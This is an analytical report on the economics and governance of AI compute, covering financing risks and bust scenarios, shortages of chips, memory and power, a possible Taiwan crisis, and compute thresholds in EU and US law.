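Lenders have become more cautious but haven't withdrawn. According to the Bank of England, some private credit funds, which lend money outside the banking system, have become choosier about data-centre deals. Derek Halpenny of the bank MUFG, quoted in The Irish Times' *US stocks sell-off deepens as AI trade cracks* (2026), thinks higher interest rates also undermine confidence in the financing. Yet SpaceX raised $32 billion of debt for access to chips in the same month. Fitzgerald found that the four companies'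 total planned capital spending had fallen only slightly by the end of October. Microsoft made the largest cut because its suppliers delivered late.

If lenders did withdraw, AI infrastructure spending would fall sharply but not stop. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2025) cited industry estimates of more than $5 trillion of such spending over five years, with about half financed from outside the hyperscalers' own cash flow, mostly by debt. Losing half of that outside money would cut spending by about a quarter, and losing all of it would cut spending by about half, before counting any cuts the companies made themselves.

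### How official warnings changed

In October 2025 Pierre-Olivier Gourinchas, then the IMF's chief economist, argued that companies were paying for the AI boom mainly with equity, so a fall in share prices needn't spread through the financial system. The Swedish outlet Realtid, in *IMF: Belånad AI-boom hotar världens marknader* ("IMF: Leveraged AI boom threatens the world's markets"), contrasts this with the IMF's position a year later, when hyperscalers' share of investment-grade bonds had risen from less than 1% in 2024 to 10% and investors were borrowing more to buy AI shares. In July 2026 the hedge fund Situational Awareness, which Leopold Aschenbrenner founded, lost money on concentrated AI bets and had to sell assets when its lenders demanded more collateral.

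The IMF saw "growing evidence" of two ways the boom could disappoint: AI capabilities might need less investment than expected, or the economic gains might be smaller, according to The Business Times' *IMF cites AI slowdown, spiking yields as looming global market risks*. It also stress-tested banks against a downturn that began with an AI slowdown and fragile bond markets. Most banks held up, but banks holding 22% of global banking assets ended with weak capital, up from 18% in the 2025 test, according to MyJoyOnline's *IMF cites AI slowdown, spiking yields as looming global market risks*.

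The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* of 26 November 2026 calls AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and warns that stress in one area is more likely to reach others. It adds that AI investment may be pushing up interest rates worldwide, which would raise the cost of borrowing to fund it.

The Bank could also draw on a recent fall in share prices. Companies in the Nasdaq Composite index lost over $4 trillion in market value in one week in November before partly recovering, according to 世界新聞網's *英國央行：AI舉債暴增 金融風險升溫*, yet spillovers to other markets were limited. This is mildly reassuring about a fall in share prices, but it is weak evidence about what would happen if a large borrower defaulted. Both institutions describe a financial system that has become more exposed to a bust, though neither predicts one. The evidence for this greater exposure is much stronger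 in 2026 than it was in 2025.

### Fibre and railways after the money ran out

In the late 1990s telecoms companies borrowed heavily to lay fibre-optic cable. Many believed that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days, which would be nearly 13-fold growth a year. The mathematician Andrew Odlyzko found that traffic was roughly doubling each year. Lucent, which made network equipment, lent customers the money to buy it. It had agreed to lend up to $2 billion to Winstar, a young telecoms company that went bankrupt in April 2001. Investment by American telecoms companies roughly halved between 2000 and 2003.

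The cables remained usable after their owners failed. Global Crossing, which had laid undersea cables, filed for bankruptcy in January 2002 with about $12 billion of debt, and a Singaporean company later bought more than 60% of it for $250 million. Buyers who paid so little could charge low prices and still make money. Traffic kept growing, and much of the unused fibre eventually carried video and cloud services.

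Britain's railway mania ended in a similar way. Railway shares peaked in 1845 and lost about two-thirds of their value by 1850. Construction continued for years, partly because investors had bought shares with a small deposit and still owed the remaining instalments. The busiest year for opening new lines was 1848. Companies abandoned about a third of the mileage that Parliament had authorised, but the network grew from about 2,400 miles in 1845 to about 6,000 in 1850, and passenger numbers roughly doubled.

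In both cases shareholders lost heavily while use of the technology kept growing. As with railways, AI data centre construction already under way would continue for a year or two after investors changed their minds. But chips become outdated much faster than cables or railway cuttings, which could still be used decades later. After five years at the recent rate of improvement, a new chip offers about seven times as much performance per dollar as the old one. Only the buildings and power connections, perhaps a third of the capex, would keep their value as fibre did.

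After a crash, cheap AI chips would probably come into use faster than fibre did. Most fibre was idle in 2001, whereas cloud companies in 2026 report more demand than they can meet.

### Cause, effect or neither

An investment bust can follow a technical slowdown, when larger models improve less than expected and investors conclude that further spending won't pay off. A bust can also cause a slowdown, if a rise in interest rates or the failure of a large lender cuts budgets while each new model is still clearly better than the last. New money would restore progress only in the second case, because in the first researchers would need to find a better method before more spending could help.

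In a third kind of bust, investors lose money but technical progress continues. This could happen if more efficient methods made many of the planned data centres unnecessary, which is the first of the IMF's two concerns. Owners would lose money as prices fell, while laboratories kept improving their models with fewer chips.

The autumn of 2026 looks most like this third case so far, although it hasn't become a bust. *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (Stanciuc, 2026) linked a drop in early November to midterm voters who backed limits on data centres. Later drops followed worries about interest rates and OpenAI's revenue. Investors didn't attribute the drops to worse AI models. Nvidia still forecast record sales of $130 billion for the following quarter.

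### The published bust scenarios

GO-Science places a market correction in 2028 in both of its slow scenarios. In Slow Burn, large technology companies prove resilient, the UK avoids a recession, and the market mostly recovers by 2030. Progress also slows after 2028, but GO-Science doesn't link the correction to any of the causes it gives for the slowdown. The bust could therefore have caused the slowdown, by tightening compute budgets, or resulted from it. Cuts in investment also hold back safety research.

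Open Frontier is closer to the third kind. Businesses find that cheap open-weight models are good enough, so the valuations of the leading developers fall and a wider correction follows. Progress slows for a separate reason, a conflict that disrupts chip supplies. Customers benefit from the correction itself, because competition keeps prices low.

In Plateau, a Centre for Future Generations scenario by Özcan and colleagues, a trade conflict raises the cost of American data centres while a recession looms, and funding dries up just as good data run short. Developers still train the largest models of mid-2026 because they have already paid for the data centres. In A Bright Winter, the ending in which FrontierAI's large training run disappoints, a second, sharper collapse follows in 2027. Start-ups fold or become consultancies, and only companies with established customers survive comfortably.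 Investors cautiously return during 2028.

Both sets probably make the bust too mild. Plateau compares its bust to the dot-com crash, but after that crash the Nasdaq took 15 years to regain its peak, and telecoms investment fell for about three years. Slow Burn's claim that the UK would avoid a recession also looks less safe than when GO-Science published it in June 2026. The Irish Times' *International Monetary Fund warns of AI-driven market correction in global economy* (2026) reports that in October the IMF described AI investment as a counterweight to the war in the Middle East and high energy prices. A bust would remove that counterweight while governments had little room to borrow. A more severe version of Slow Burn would combine the correction with high interest rates and a recession.

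### Two years after a bust

Suppose that all purchases of AI chips stopped at once, which is more extreme than any of these scenarios. If sales had been growing 2.5-fold a year and chips lasted five years, about 94% of the installed compute would still work two years later. With a three-year life, about 60% would.

Owners would have good reason to keep those chips running. An H100 with its share of cooling and other equipment draws roughly 1.4 kilowatts. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity costs about $1,000 a year, compared with a purchase price of around $30,000 for the chip. A bankrupt owner's creditors would earn more by renting the chip out cheaply than by switching it off.

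Most AI services would therefore survive. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta could fund their models from their other businesses, and people could keep using open-weight models they had already downloaded. Even with no revenue, Anthropic's $131 billion would pay for more than three years of compute at its third-quarter 2026 spending rate, but less than two years at the average rate of its long-term commitments. Smaller laboratories and cloud companies with heavy debts would be at much greater risk. Customers who had relied on prices below cost would have to pay more or switch to a weaker model.

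GO-Science's two slow scenarios imply that a downturn would delay AI's transformative effects without removing the potential for them. This is well supported for systems that already exist. Businesses would have cheap computing and years of work left in adopting AI, much as internet companies had after 2001. The case is weaker for anything that needs larger models. Slow Burn suggests that transformative capabilities would require new architectures, and a downturn would cut the budgets of the researchers looking for them. Cheap second-hand chips might partly make up for this by letting universities and small companies test methods that the leading laboratories had ignored.

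Frontier training would suffer most. Two years after a complete halt, the largest training runs would have to use ageing chips that also served paying customers, and many half-built data centres would be standing empty. Finishing them could take less time than building new ones if owners had kept their power connections and chip factories hadn't closed production lines.

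## Shortages of power and chips, and a Taiwan crisis

Even a company with plenty of money can add compute only as fast as chip factories, memory makers and power companies can supply it, and at the end of 2026 buyers are waiting on all three. These shortages slow compute growth, but a war or blockade around Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced processors, could cut off most new AI chips at once.

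### From silicon wafer to data centre

An AI chip starts as a silicon wafer in a factory called a fab. Lithography machines print the circuits with light, and the finest circuits need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. A packaging plant then mounts the processor beside stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which supply it with data quickly. The finished chip needs a data centre with enough electricity.

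| Step | Main suppliers | Time to add capacity |
|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography machines | ASML (Netherlands) | A year or more from order to delivery |
| Leading-edge fabs | TSMC, followed by Samsung and Intel | About 2 years to upgrade a fab, 4–5 to build one |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | Several years for a new fab |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC | 1–2 years to double output |
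| Large gas turbines | GE Vernova, Siemens Energy, Mitsubishi Heavy Industries | 5 years or more for many buyers |
| Grid connection | Local utilities and grid operators | 4–8 years if it needs a new transmission line |

The Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes nearly all leading AI processors, including those that Nvidia, Google and Amazon design. Chen (2026), *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight*, reported that TSMC's two newest process generations, 3 and 2 nanometres, were in short supply in September, and that Nvidia and Apple took most of the capacity. By July TSMC expected to need 1.9 times as much chipmaking equipment as it had first planned, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase*. Suppliers that used to deliver tools in three to six months now take up to eight months, and TSMC has reportedly stopped haggling over prices so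 that its tools arrive on time.

TSMC also dominates packaging, with a method called CoWoS. In July its chief executive described CoWoS capacity as "extremely tight" (Wang 2026, *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion*). AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026) expects capacity to double from 130,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026 to 260,000 by 2028, which is 1.4-fold a year. Tom's Hardware cites industry estimates of 106,000 in 2026 and 227,000 in 2027, a 2.1-fold rise. If the computing power on each packaged wafer also grew 1.5-fold a year, deliveries of computing power could grow between 2.1-fold and 3.2-fold a year. Computing power sold has recently grown 2.5-fold a year, which is within that range, so packaging might or might not hold growth below the recent trend.

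### The memory shortage

HBM is a form of DRAM, the working memory in ordinary computers, and memory makers produce it from the same wafer capacity as other DRAM. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron make about 90% of the world's DRAM, according to Engadget's *There is no end in sight for the GPU supply problem*. Data centres will take about 70% of all DRAM in 2026. A standard 16-gigabit chip cost about $8.70 under contract in October 2025 and $48 in September 2026, according to Sözcü's *Parasını verseler de alamayacaklar*.

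So far, buyers of laptops, phones and games consoles have absorbed much of the shortage, because memory makers earn more from data centres and serve them first. That protects AI developers only for a while. Taking all the remaining 30% of the memory supply would give data centres a one-time increase of 43%.

Memory makers expect a long shortage. SK Hynix forecasts that demand will exceed capacity until 2030, according to Root.cz's *Nedostatek pamětí může trvat až do roku 2030, říká výrobce SK Hynix*. One of its new plants, which will cost $13 billion, won't start until then. Micron's chief executive expects supply to be tighter in 2027 and 2028 than in 2026. In *Memory chip CEO warns 2027 shortage will be so bad*, Herbst (2026) reported that the head of Team Group, a Taiwanese maker of memory modules, expects the worst to last until mid-2027 and doesn't expect supply to match demand before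 late 2028.

The research firm TrendForce disagrees and expects memory prices to stabilise in the second half of 2027 and fall in 2028, according to Tom's Hardware's *Memory shortage could ease years earlier than RAM makers claim*. High prices have already reduced demand for consumer electronics, Chinese cloud companies are buying less server memory, and new fabs should open by 2028. The chief executive of the computer maker Acer has accused memory makers of exaggerating the shortage to protect their margins.

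The makers have an interest in that forecast, but SK Hynix has also signed long-term agreements for more than half of its planned 2027 and 2028 capacity, which are better evidence. Supply is also slow to change. CSIS's *AI Has a Memory Problem* reports that a new memory fab costs $15–20 billion and takes several years, and SK Hynix's new plants are unlikely to help before late 2027, according to CSIS's *The United States’ Accelerating Memory Chip Crunch*. The two camps therefore disagree mostly about demand. If memory prices fall in 2028, a planner will need to check whether factories have produced more or AI companies have ordered less, because only a drop in orders would suggest an investment bust.

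### Electricity

The International Energy Agency's *Energy and AI* (2025) projected that data centres' electricity use would rise from 415 terawatt-hours in 2024 to about 945 in 2030, just under 3% of the world's electricity. Epoch AI expected AI data centres alone to reach 1.2%. The world can generate that much, but a large data centre needs its power delivered to one site, and the agency estimated that grid problems could delay about a fifth of planned projects.

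In a 2024 study of the limits to scaling, Epoch AI projected that a training run on the trend line would need about 6 gigawatts in 2030, and that a single campus could supply 1 to 5. It later found that the power demand of frontier AI was growing about 2.1-fold a year. If demand grows at that rate to reach 6 gigawatts in 2030, a run would need about 2.9 gigawatts in 2029 and 1.4 in 2028. It would outgrow a 1-gigawatt campus around the end of 2027 and a 5-gigawatt campus just before 2030. Developers could then split a run between sites, which Epoch AI estimated in the 2024 study could together supply 2 to 45 gigawatts. Power would therefore affect where companies train models before it limited the models' size.

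Local decisions can interfere sooner, as in Texas. On 3 August 2026 Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of data centres seeking a grid connection, and ERCOT, which runs most of the state's grid, stopped approving new sites of 75 megawatts or more to switch on. In September Abbott also halted their environmental permits. Permits resumed on 16 November, but National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads* found no sign by 28 November that ERCOT had lifted its own pause. ERCOT's reports are due on 10 December. Abbott lost the November election to Gina Hinojosa, who promised to keep approvals paused until legislators pass new laws, according to La Nación's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*. The pause could therefore run well into 2027.

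The pause affects less than the headlines suggested. Developers had asked ERCOT for more than 474 gigawatts, five times the state's record demand, but many of those projects will never be built. In September ERCOT put only 66.4 gigawatts in its top tier. That is still almost three-quarters of the state's record, so a long pause would delay a great deal of compute.

### Gas turbines and on-site power

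A developer can avoid waiting for the grid by generating its own electricity, usually from gas, but turbines are scarce too. GE Vernova's backlog reached 116 gigawatts in July, and the company was taking reservations for 2031 (Martucci, 2026, *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW*). It expects the backlog to reach at least 130 gigawatts by the end of the year, and about a fifth of its buyers are data-centre operators (ServerNews, *Портфолио заказаов GE Vernova достигло $197 млрд*). Siemens Energy's backlog was close to 70 gigawatts in August, with waits of three years or more (Penrod, 2026, *Siemens’ gas turbine backlog nears 70 GW as company expands manufacturing*).

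Together those two summer backlogs equal almost three years of the industry's output, which the consultancy Wood Mackenzie puts at 60 to 70 gigawatts a year. Jefferies analysts expect output to reach 111 gigawatts by 2030 but demand to reach 129, according to cash.ch's *Flugzeugtriebwerke für KI*. In February Wood Mackenzie put the average wait for a gas turbine at almost five years and forecast that it would begin to shorten by 2027, according to The Vanguard USA's *Oak Ridge report puts gas turbine waits past five years*. By November a Wood Mackenzie analyst put the wait in the United States at six years.

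Smaller turbines take only 18 to 36 months to get, so data-centre builders buy those, sometimes more than 100 for one site. In April the AI infrastructure company Crusoe ordered 13 turbines based on jet engines, with a combined capacity of 650 megawatts. Other builders look for used turbines. One pair of 14.5-megawatt turbines sold for $12.5 million. New ones would have cost about $35 million and taken five years. An analyst at Enverus, an energy data company, doubts that second-hand turbines can make up for much of the delay.

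AI companies can outbid most other buyers of turbines. A new turbine costs $2–2.5 million per megawatt, while the roughly 700 H100s that a megawatt can run cost about $21 million. Doubling the turbine's price would add about a tenth to the combined cost. High prices alone are unlikely to stop AI developers, though higher prices may raise electricity bills for everyone else. The number of turbines that factories can build is a firmer limit.

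### Taiwan's share and what is moving abroad

In 2022 Taiwan had 69% of the world's capacity to make processors below 10 nanometres, and South Korea had the rest, according to *Emerging Resilience in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2024), by Boston Consulting Group and the Semiconductor Industry Association. Taiwan's share of AI processors is probably higher, since TSMC makes nearly all of them. The same study projected that by 2032 Taiwan's share would fall to 47% and the United States' share would rise from zero to 28%.

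TSMC already makes 4-nanometre chips in Arizona and has planned a second fab there for 3-nanometre chips from 2027. CFG reported in 2025 that 30% of TSMC's most advanced production would be in Arizona once its American fabs were running. Samsung and Intel are also expanding in the United States. Arizona wafers must be packaged to become finished AI chips, and AsiaAI.FYI advises readers to watch how much of that output still has to go to Taiwan for this step. GlobalFoundries will make one packaging component for TSMC in the United States, but it won't increase production until the first half of 2028. A blockade of Taiwan before then could hold up American wafers as well as Taiwanese ones. A wider conflict in East Asia could also disrupt South Korea, where the two largest memory makers are based.

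A long Chinese blockade could shut down Taiwan's chip factories without destroying them, because Taiwan imports nearly all its fuel and the factories need foreign chemicals, spare parts and engineers. Boston Consulting Group and the Semiconductor Industry Association estimated in 2021 that replacing Taiwan's contract chipmakers after a permanent loss would take at least three years and $350 billion. In January 2024 Bloomberg Economics estimated that a war would cost about $10 trillion, or 10% of world output, and a blockade about half that. These figures are rough because nobody knows how long a conflict would last or which countries would join it.

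In 2025 CFG reported that forecasters gave a 30% chance of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan before 2035. Spread evenly, that is about 3.7% a year, or roughly one in seven for the four years from 2027 to 2030. The figure is more than a year old, and the risk may vary from year to year. It also excludes a blockade without an invasion, and counting blockades would raise the chance of a serious interruption to chip supply.

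Moving chip factories out of Taiwan may make a crisis there less damaging but more likely. CFG describes the idea of a "Silicon Shield", in which China avoids a war partly because it depends on Taiwan's chips. American export controls have already cut China off from Taiwan's AI chips, and fabs in Arizona would leave the United States with less to lose if it didn't defend the island. This argument assumes that chips weigh heavily in Chinese decisions about Taiwan, but China's claim to the island is much older than TSMC.

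### Slow growth and lost factories over five years

Slow grid connections reduce the growth rate of compute, while losing chip factories reduces the level of production, which can later grow as fast as before but from a much lower starting point.

Epoch AI estimated that installed AI compute was growing 2.3-fold a year and the power AI uses 1.6-fold. The difference comes from chips that do more computation per watt:

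compute growth = power growth × growth in compute per watt

2.3 = 1.6 × 1.44

If grid delays hold power growth to 1.2-fold a year while chips' compute per watt keeps improving 1.44-fold a year, compute grows about 1.73-fold a year.

In the other case, suppose a conflict cuts new chip production by 90% at the start of the first year. If installed compute had been growing 2.3-fold a year, the latest year's chips would make up 57 of every 100 units installed. Production falls to 5.7 units a year for three years while companies build replacement factories. It returns to 57 units in the fourth year and then grows 2.3-fold a year again. In both cases, owners keep all their existing chips running.

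| End of year | Trend | Slow grid connections | Lost factories |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 230 | 173 | 106 |
| 2 | 529 | 298 | 111 |
| 3 | 1,220 | 513 | 117 |
| 4 | 2,800 | 885 | 173 |
| 5 | 6,440 | 1,530 | 303 |

Even if 90% of chip production were lost, installed compute would not fall. Existing services could continue, but almost all growth would stop for three years. If grid connections are slow, compute still grows 15-fold in five years, and users might hardly notice a problem in the first year.

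After five years, slow connections leave compute about 1.7 years behind the trend, and the delay grows by about four months a year. Losing factories leaves it 3.7 years behind, but that delay levels off at about four years because growth has recovered. Slow connections would take more than eleven years to cause a four-year delay.

The result depends more on how long rebuilding takes than on how much production survives. If a quarter of production survived instead of a tenth, installed compute in the fifth year would be about 330 instead of 303. If production stayed at a tenth for all five years, installed compute would be 128. If every chip installed before the conflict had worn out by the fifth year, it would be about 200 instead of 303. A six-month blockade that left the factories intact would have a much smaller effect. Compute would reach 165 instead of 230 after one year, about five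 months behind the trend.

The loss of factories would quickly constrain frontier training. Developers could at first keep enlarging their training runs by diverting chips from serving customers. But on recent trends, the largest run would use about 10% of the world's installed AI compute by late 2027. Another fourfold increase would require over a third of all AI chips, more than any single company is likely to control.

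### Who gains from each shortage

When electricity is the limit, the most valuable asset is a site that already has a connection. Its owner can swap old chips for new ones that do more computation on the same power, while rivals that have money and chips must still wait for a transformer. Companies that can pay for their own generators also gain, as do countries that build power stations and grids quickly. In GO-Science's Slow Burn scenario, China has "unrivalled energy and manufacturing capacity". Designers of efficient chips can charge more, and older chips lose value because they do less computation with scarce power.

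If Taiwan's chip factories were lost, existing chips would become more valuable. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta would own much of the world's compute, and a new competitor could hardly buy enough to compete at any price. Electricity would stop being scarce, because power stations ordered earlier would keep opening while few new chips arrived to use them. Samsung and Intel would gain customers if their plants were outside the conflict, and developers of small, efficient models would gain users. China would probably lose less AI compute than the United States, because export controls already keep it from buying TSMC's AI chips, though a war could bring other sanctions. A country such as Britain, which relies on foreign cloud companies for much of its compute, could be among the last customers served.

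### Open Frontier and the missing branch

The 2026 UK scenarios include shortages of both power and chips. Augmented Growth, where demand outgrows the grid, resembles the slow-grid case. Open Frontier, where conflict disrupts chip supplies and progress slows after 2028, is closer to a Taiwan crisis. GO-Science places the conflict in East Asia and adds export controls as a second constraint. In this scenario, businesses turn to open-weight models that need less compute, and Chinese systems become the default outside the United States and Europe, which is a plausible result of a chip shortage.

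GO-Science doesn't name Taiwan in the scenario, and it leaves open whether factories are lost or shipments are delayed. The rest of the scenario suggests a limited disruption, because by 2030 the AI market has stabilised, prices are affordable and AI is adding considerably to economic growth. A war on the scale that Bloomberg Economics estimated would overwhelm those gains. Affordable prices are also hard to explain when chips are scarce. Competition between models doesn't make the hardware they run on cheaper, so the saving would have to come from better algorithms.

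GO-Science expects gradual improvement after 2030, which fits a lasting slowdown in growth better than a loss of factories. In the worked example, compute grew 1.75-fold in the fifth year and its growth was accelerating. A government that planned for a slow decade after a conflict in 2028 could instead face a sudden recovery in the early 2030s.

Few other scenario sets treat a chip-supply crisis as a separate branch. In *AI 2027*, China and the United States move military forces around Taiwan, but neither ending includes an attack. CFG discusses the danger at length in the background to its scenarios but doesn't make it one of their axes.

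The method probably explains part of this. Scenario axes describe conditions in a given year, such as how far countries cooperate, whereas a blockade is an event with a date, and it can disappear when writers convert it into a score. GO-Science describes the low end of its cooperation axis as a world of conflict in which "AI supply chains are disrupted". Yet the supply of compute grows in its Transformation Economy scenario, which has the lowest possible score of 1, while the disruption occurs in Open Frontier, which scores 2.

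Scenario writers may leave Taiwan out for other reasons. A war there would dominate any scenario that included it, so a department testing a policy on AI in schools would learn mostly about a recession and a military emergency. A government may also be reluctant to publish a detailed story about a war between named countries. Writers may consider an invasion by 2030 too unlikely to include, although a one-in-seven chance is high enough to matter for plans that depend on chips.

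A short variant would avoid most of these problems. Writers could take a faster scenario such as Augmented Growth, cut the supply of new AI chips by 90% in a stated year, and change nothing else at first. Users would then decide which services to keep running on the remaining compute, and for how many years. A second version with a six-month interruption would show which of those decisions depended on how severe the crisis was.

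## How the compute a paradigm needs affects concentration and regulation

Only a few companies make AI chips, which leaves the supply vulnerable in a crisis but also gives governments a way to oversee AI developers. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) makes the main case for this approach, called compute governance. Compute governance works only if advanced AI needs a great deal of compute, so a shift to a paradigm that needs much less could undermine it.

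### The case for governing compute

The argument has three premises:

1. Training the most capable AI systems takes vast amounts of compute.
2. Few organisations can pay for it.
3. Governments can find, measure and cut off compute on that scale.

If all three hold, only a few companies can develop frontier AI, and governments can supervise them.

Sastry and colleagues base the claim about governments on four properties of AI hardware. One is that compute is detectable, because a large training run needs thousands of chips and a great deal of power. A cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts before networking and cooling, so a government can find it through permits, grid connections or satellite images. Regulators can't tell from this evidence what the owner is training, so they also need the owner's reports.

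Compute is excludable because whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it. Nobody can do that with a published algorithm, and the US government tried and failed to restrict the RSA encryption method in the 1970s. Compute is also quantifiable, since officials can count chips and look up their speed. Finally, the supply chain is concentrated in a few companies, including TSMC, ASML and Nvidia. Nvidia had over 90% of the market for data-centre AI chip design when Sastry and colleagues wrote.

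Governments could use these properties to learn who is training large models, to steer compute towards beneficial projects, or to cut off developers who break the rules. Sastry and colleagues want oversight to begin before deployment because a finished model is hard to contain. Running one copy may take only a few dozen chips, and thieves can copy the parameters. Sastry and colleagues also warn that governments could use the same powers to invade privacy or entrench authoritarian rule.

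### What falling compute requirements change

Algorithmic progress is the most widely discussed structural threat to compute governance, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). Suppose a leading developer trains a model with 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the size of the largest run Epoch AI knows of, and the compute needed to match it then falls threefold a year. A second-tier developer can afford a tenth as much, 5 × 10^25. The requirement falls to 1.7 × 10^26 after one year and 5.6 × 10^25 after two, so the smaller developer can match the model after about 2.1 years. In general:

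years to catch up = ln(budget ratio) ÷ ln(yearly efficiency gain)

If chip performance per dollar also improves 1.49-fold a year, the cost of matching the model falls about 4.5-fold a year, so others can match it sooner.

| Budget compared with the leader's | Years to match today's frontier, better algorithms only | Years with cheaper chips as well |
|---|---|---|
| One tenth | 2.1 | 1.5 |
| One hundredth | 4.2 | 3.1 |
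| One thousandth | 6.3 | 4.6 |

If the leader's training compute grows fivefold a year while the smaller developer's budget stays flat, the leader's compute advantage will have grown from 10-fold to about 65-fold by the time the smaller developer matches the leader's current model. If both budgets stay flat, the smaller developer remains a year and a half behind.

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes two effects of greater efficiency, adapted from *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (2020). The access effect is that a given level of performance becomes cheaper, so more developers reach it. For example, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The performance effect is that a given budget buys better performance, so the largest spenders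 also improve and tend to discover new capabilities, including dangerous ones, before smaller developers reach them.

A bigger budget gives developers less of an advantage if performance reaches a ceiling. Computers have read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so spending more no longer gives a developer a meaningful lead on that task. If AI's usefulness plateaued, advanced AI would tend to spread to more developers, although the leaders might keep their customers by building AI into products people already use.

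The basic model assumes that everyone benefits from better algorithms at the same time. Pilz and colleagues point out that leading developers increasingly keep their methods secret, which delays followers. A developer that publishes its model's parameters helps followers catch up, because they can use the model without paying to train it.

Supervising the largest spenders therefore gives governments only a limited period of early warning. In the example, a developer with a tenth of the leader's budget could train an equivalent model about a year and a half after the leader.

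### DeepSeek and the open-weight lag

GO-Science describes R1, the model DeepSeek released in January 2025, as trained "at a fraction of the cost" of Western competitors. The best-known cost figure, $5.6 million, comes from DeepSeek's technical report on V3, the language model on which R1 is based. It covers only the final training run, 2.8 million chip-hours on Nvidia H800s at an assumed $2 an hour, and leaves out earlier research and experiments. The reasoning training for R1 added about $294,000, according to the version of the R1 paper that *Nature* published in 2025. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek had spent more than $500 million on chips overall.

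V3's efficiency gain was real but fairly close to the trend. The model uses about 37 billion of its parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. At six operations per parameter per token, its training took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a sixth of GPT-4's training compute. V3 came out 21 months after GPT-4, and a threefold yearly efficiency gain would have cut the compute needed about sevenfold over that period. V3 was also better than the original GPT-4, and CFG considers it comparable to GPT-4o, which suggests that DeepSeek was somewhat ahead of the trend.

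DeepSeek showed that a skilled team with about 2,000 chips could come close to the leading models of the day. A newcomer would need more than $6 million to do the same, because it would have to pay for the research as well as the training run.

Epoch AI estimated in late 2024 that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by 5 to 22 months, depending on the test. In October 2025 it put the average lag at about three months on its Capabilities Index. A more recent comparison is in points, which don't convert directly into months. Xiaomi's open-weight MiMo-V2.6-Pro scored 46.3 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, according to SiliconANGLE's *Xiaomi introduces Mimo-V2.6 series open-source AI model family* (September 2026), while Artificial Analysis gave Anthropic's closed Claude Opus 5.5 a score of 58.

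A three-month lag is much shorter than the worked example predicts. If followers caught up only through efficiency gains, a lag that short would mean that the leaders spend only about 1.5 times as much on a training run as open-weight developers. The real difference is probably larger, so followers probably also catch up in other ways. They can copy published methods or train on the outputs of leading models, as OpenAI accused DeepSeek of doing. Test scores may also exaggerate how close followers are to the leaders. If followers learn from the leaders' models, their low costs are weak evidence of what it costs to reach the frontier first.

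CFG expects open-weight developers to fall further behind if progress is fast, because closed laboratories can use their own systems to extend their lead. GO-Science expects a highly concentrated frontier in 2030, while many less advanced capabilities become cheap commodities. The access and performance effects would together produce that result, but only as long as more compute leads to better models.

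### Can governments still find and withhold compute?

Compute becomes harder to detect if developers split training among smaller sites. This could hide runs much smaller than one on the 2030 trend line, but a run on the trend line would still need about 6 gigawatts in total, which is too much to hide this way.

Withholding chips has also had mixed results. Nvidia slowed the connections between its H800 chips to comply with American export controls, and DeepSeek's engineers worked around the limit. Sastry and colleagues warned that such controls encourage smuggling and the use of more low-grade chips, and that over time they could lead China to build a supply chain without American involvement. A government that uses its control over chips may therefore weaken that control in later decades. Governments also can't recall open-weight models that people have already downloaded.

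### Compute thresholds in law

The European Union's AI Act uses training compute to help identify models that need extra scrutiny. The European Commission's guidelines treat a model that can generate language, images or video as general-purpose if its training used more than 10^23 FLOP. Above 10^25 FLOP, the Act presumes that the model poses systemic risk, meaning possible large-scale harm across the EU market. The Commission can also designate models as posing systemic risk, according to the copy of the guidelines published by PPC Land (2025).

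Developers of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, secure it against attack and report serious incidents. They can use evidence about what the model can do to contest the presumption that it poses systemic risk, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The law firm Freshfields notes that they may have to notify the Commission before training ends, and that the Commission can revise the threshold. A company that modifies someone else's model can become responsible for it if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute, according to Slaughter and May's *Long-awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*.

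In the United States, a 2023 executive order required developers to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations. President Trump revoked it in January 2025, but California and New York have since adopted the same threshold. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning toward the total. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue have additional duties under the act, such as publishing a safety framework. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027.

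These thresholds no longer apply only to the few companies that can afford frontier training. At V3's reported cost per operation, a run of 10^25 FLOP would cost about $17 million and a run of 10^26 about $170 million. Both figures will fall as chips improve. California's revenue test partly solves this problem by exempting smaller companies from the heaviest duties.

### Hooker's criticism and the replies

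*On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024) calls current compute thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Better data and training methods keep changing how much a given amount of compute can achieve. Aya 23, a model with 8 billion parameters, easily outperforms the older BLOOM, which has 176 billion. Lawmakers have never justified the numbers they chose, and researchers have a poor record of predicting which abilities will appear at a given scale.

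Hooker also found the measure easy to manipulate. The rules didn't specify how to count models that activate only part of their network, or products that combine several models. The American order set a lower threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological data, but developers could avoid it by keeping such data below half of the total. Hooker recommended adjusting the threshold each year to the models released and combining it with an index of several risk measures.

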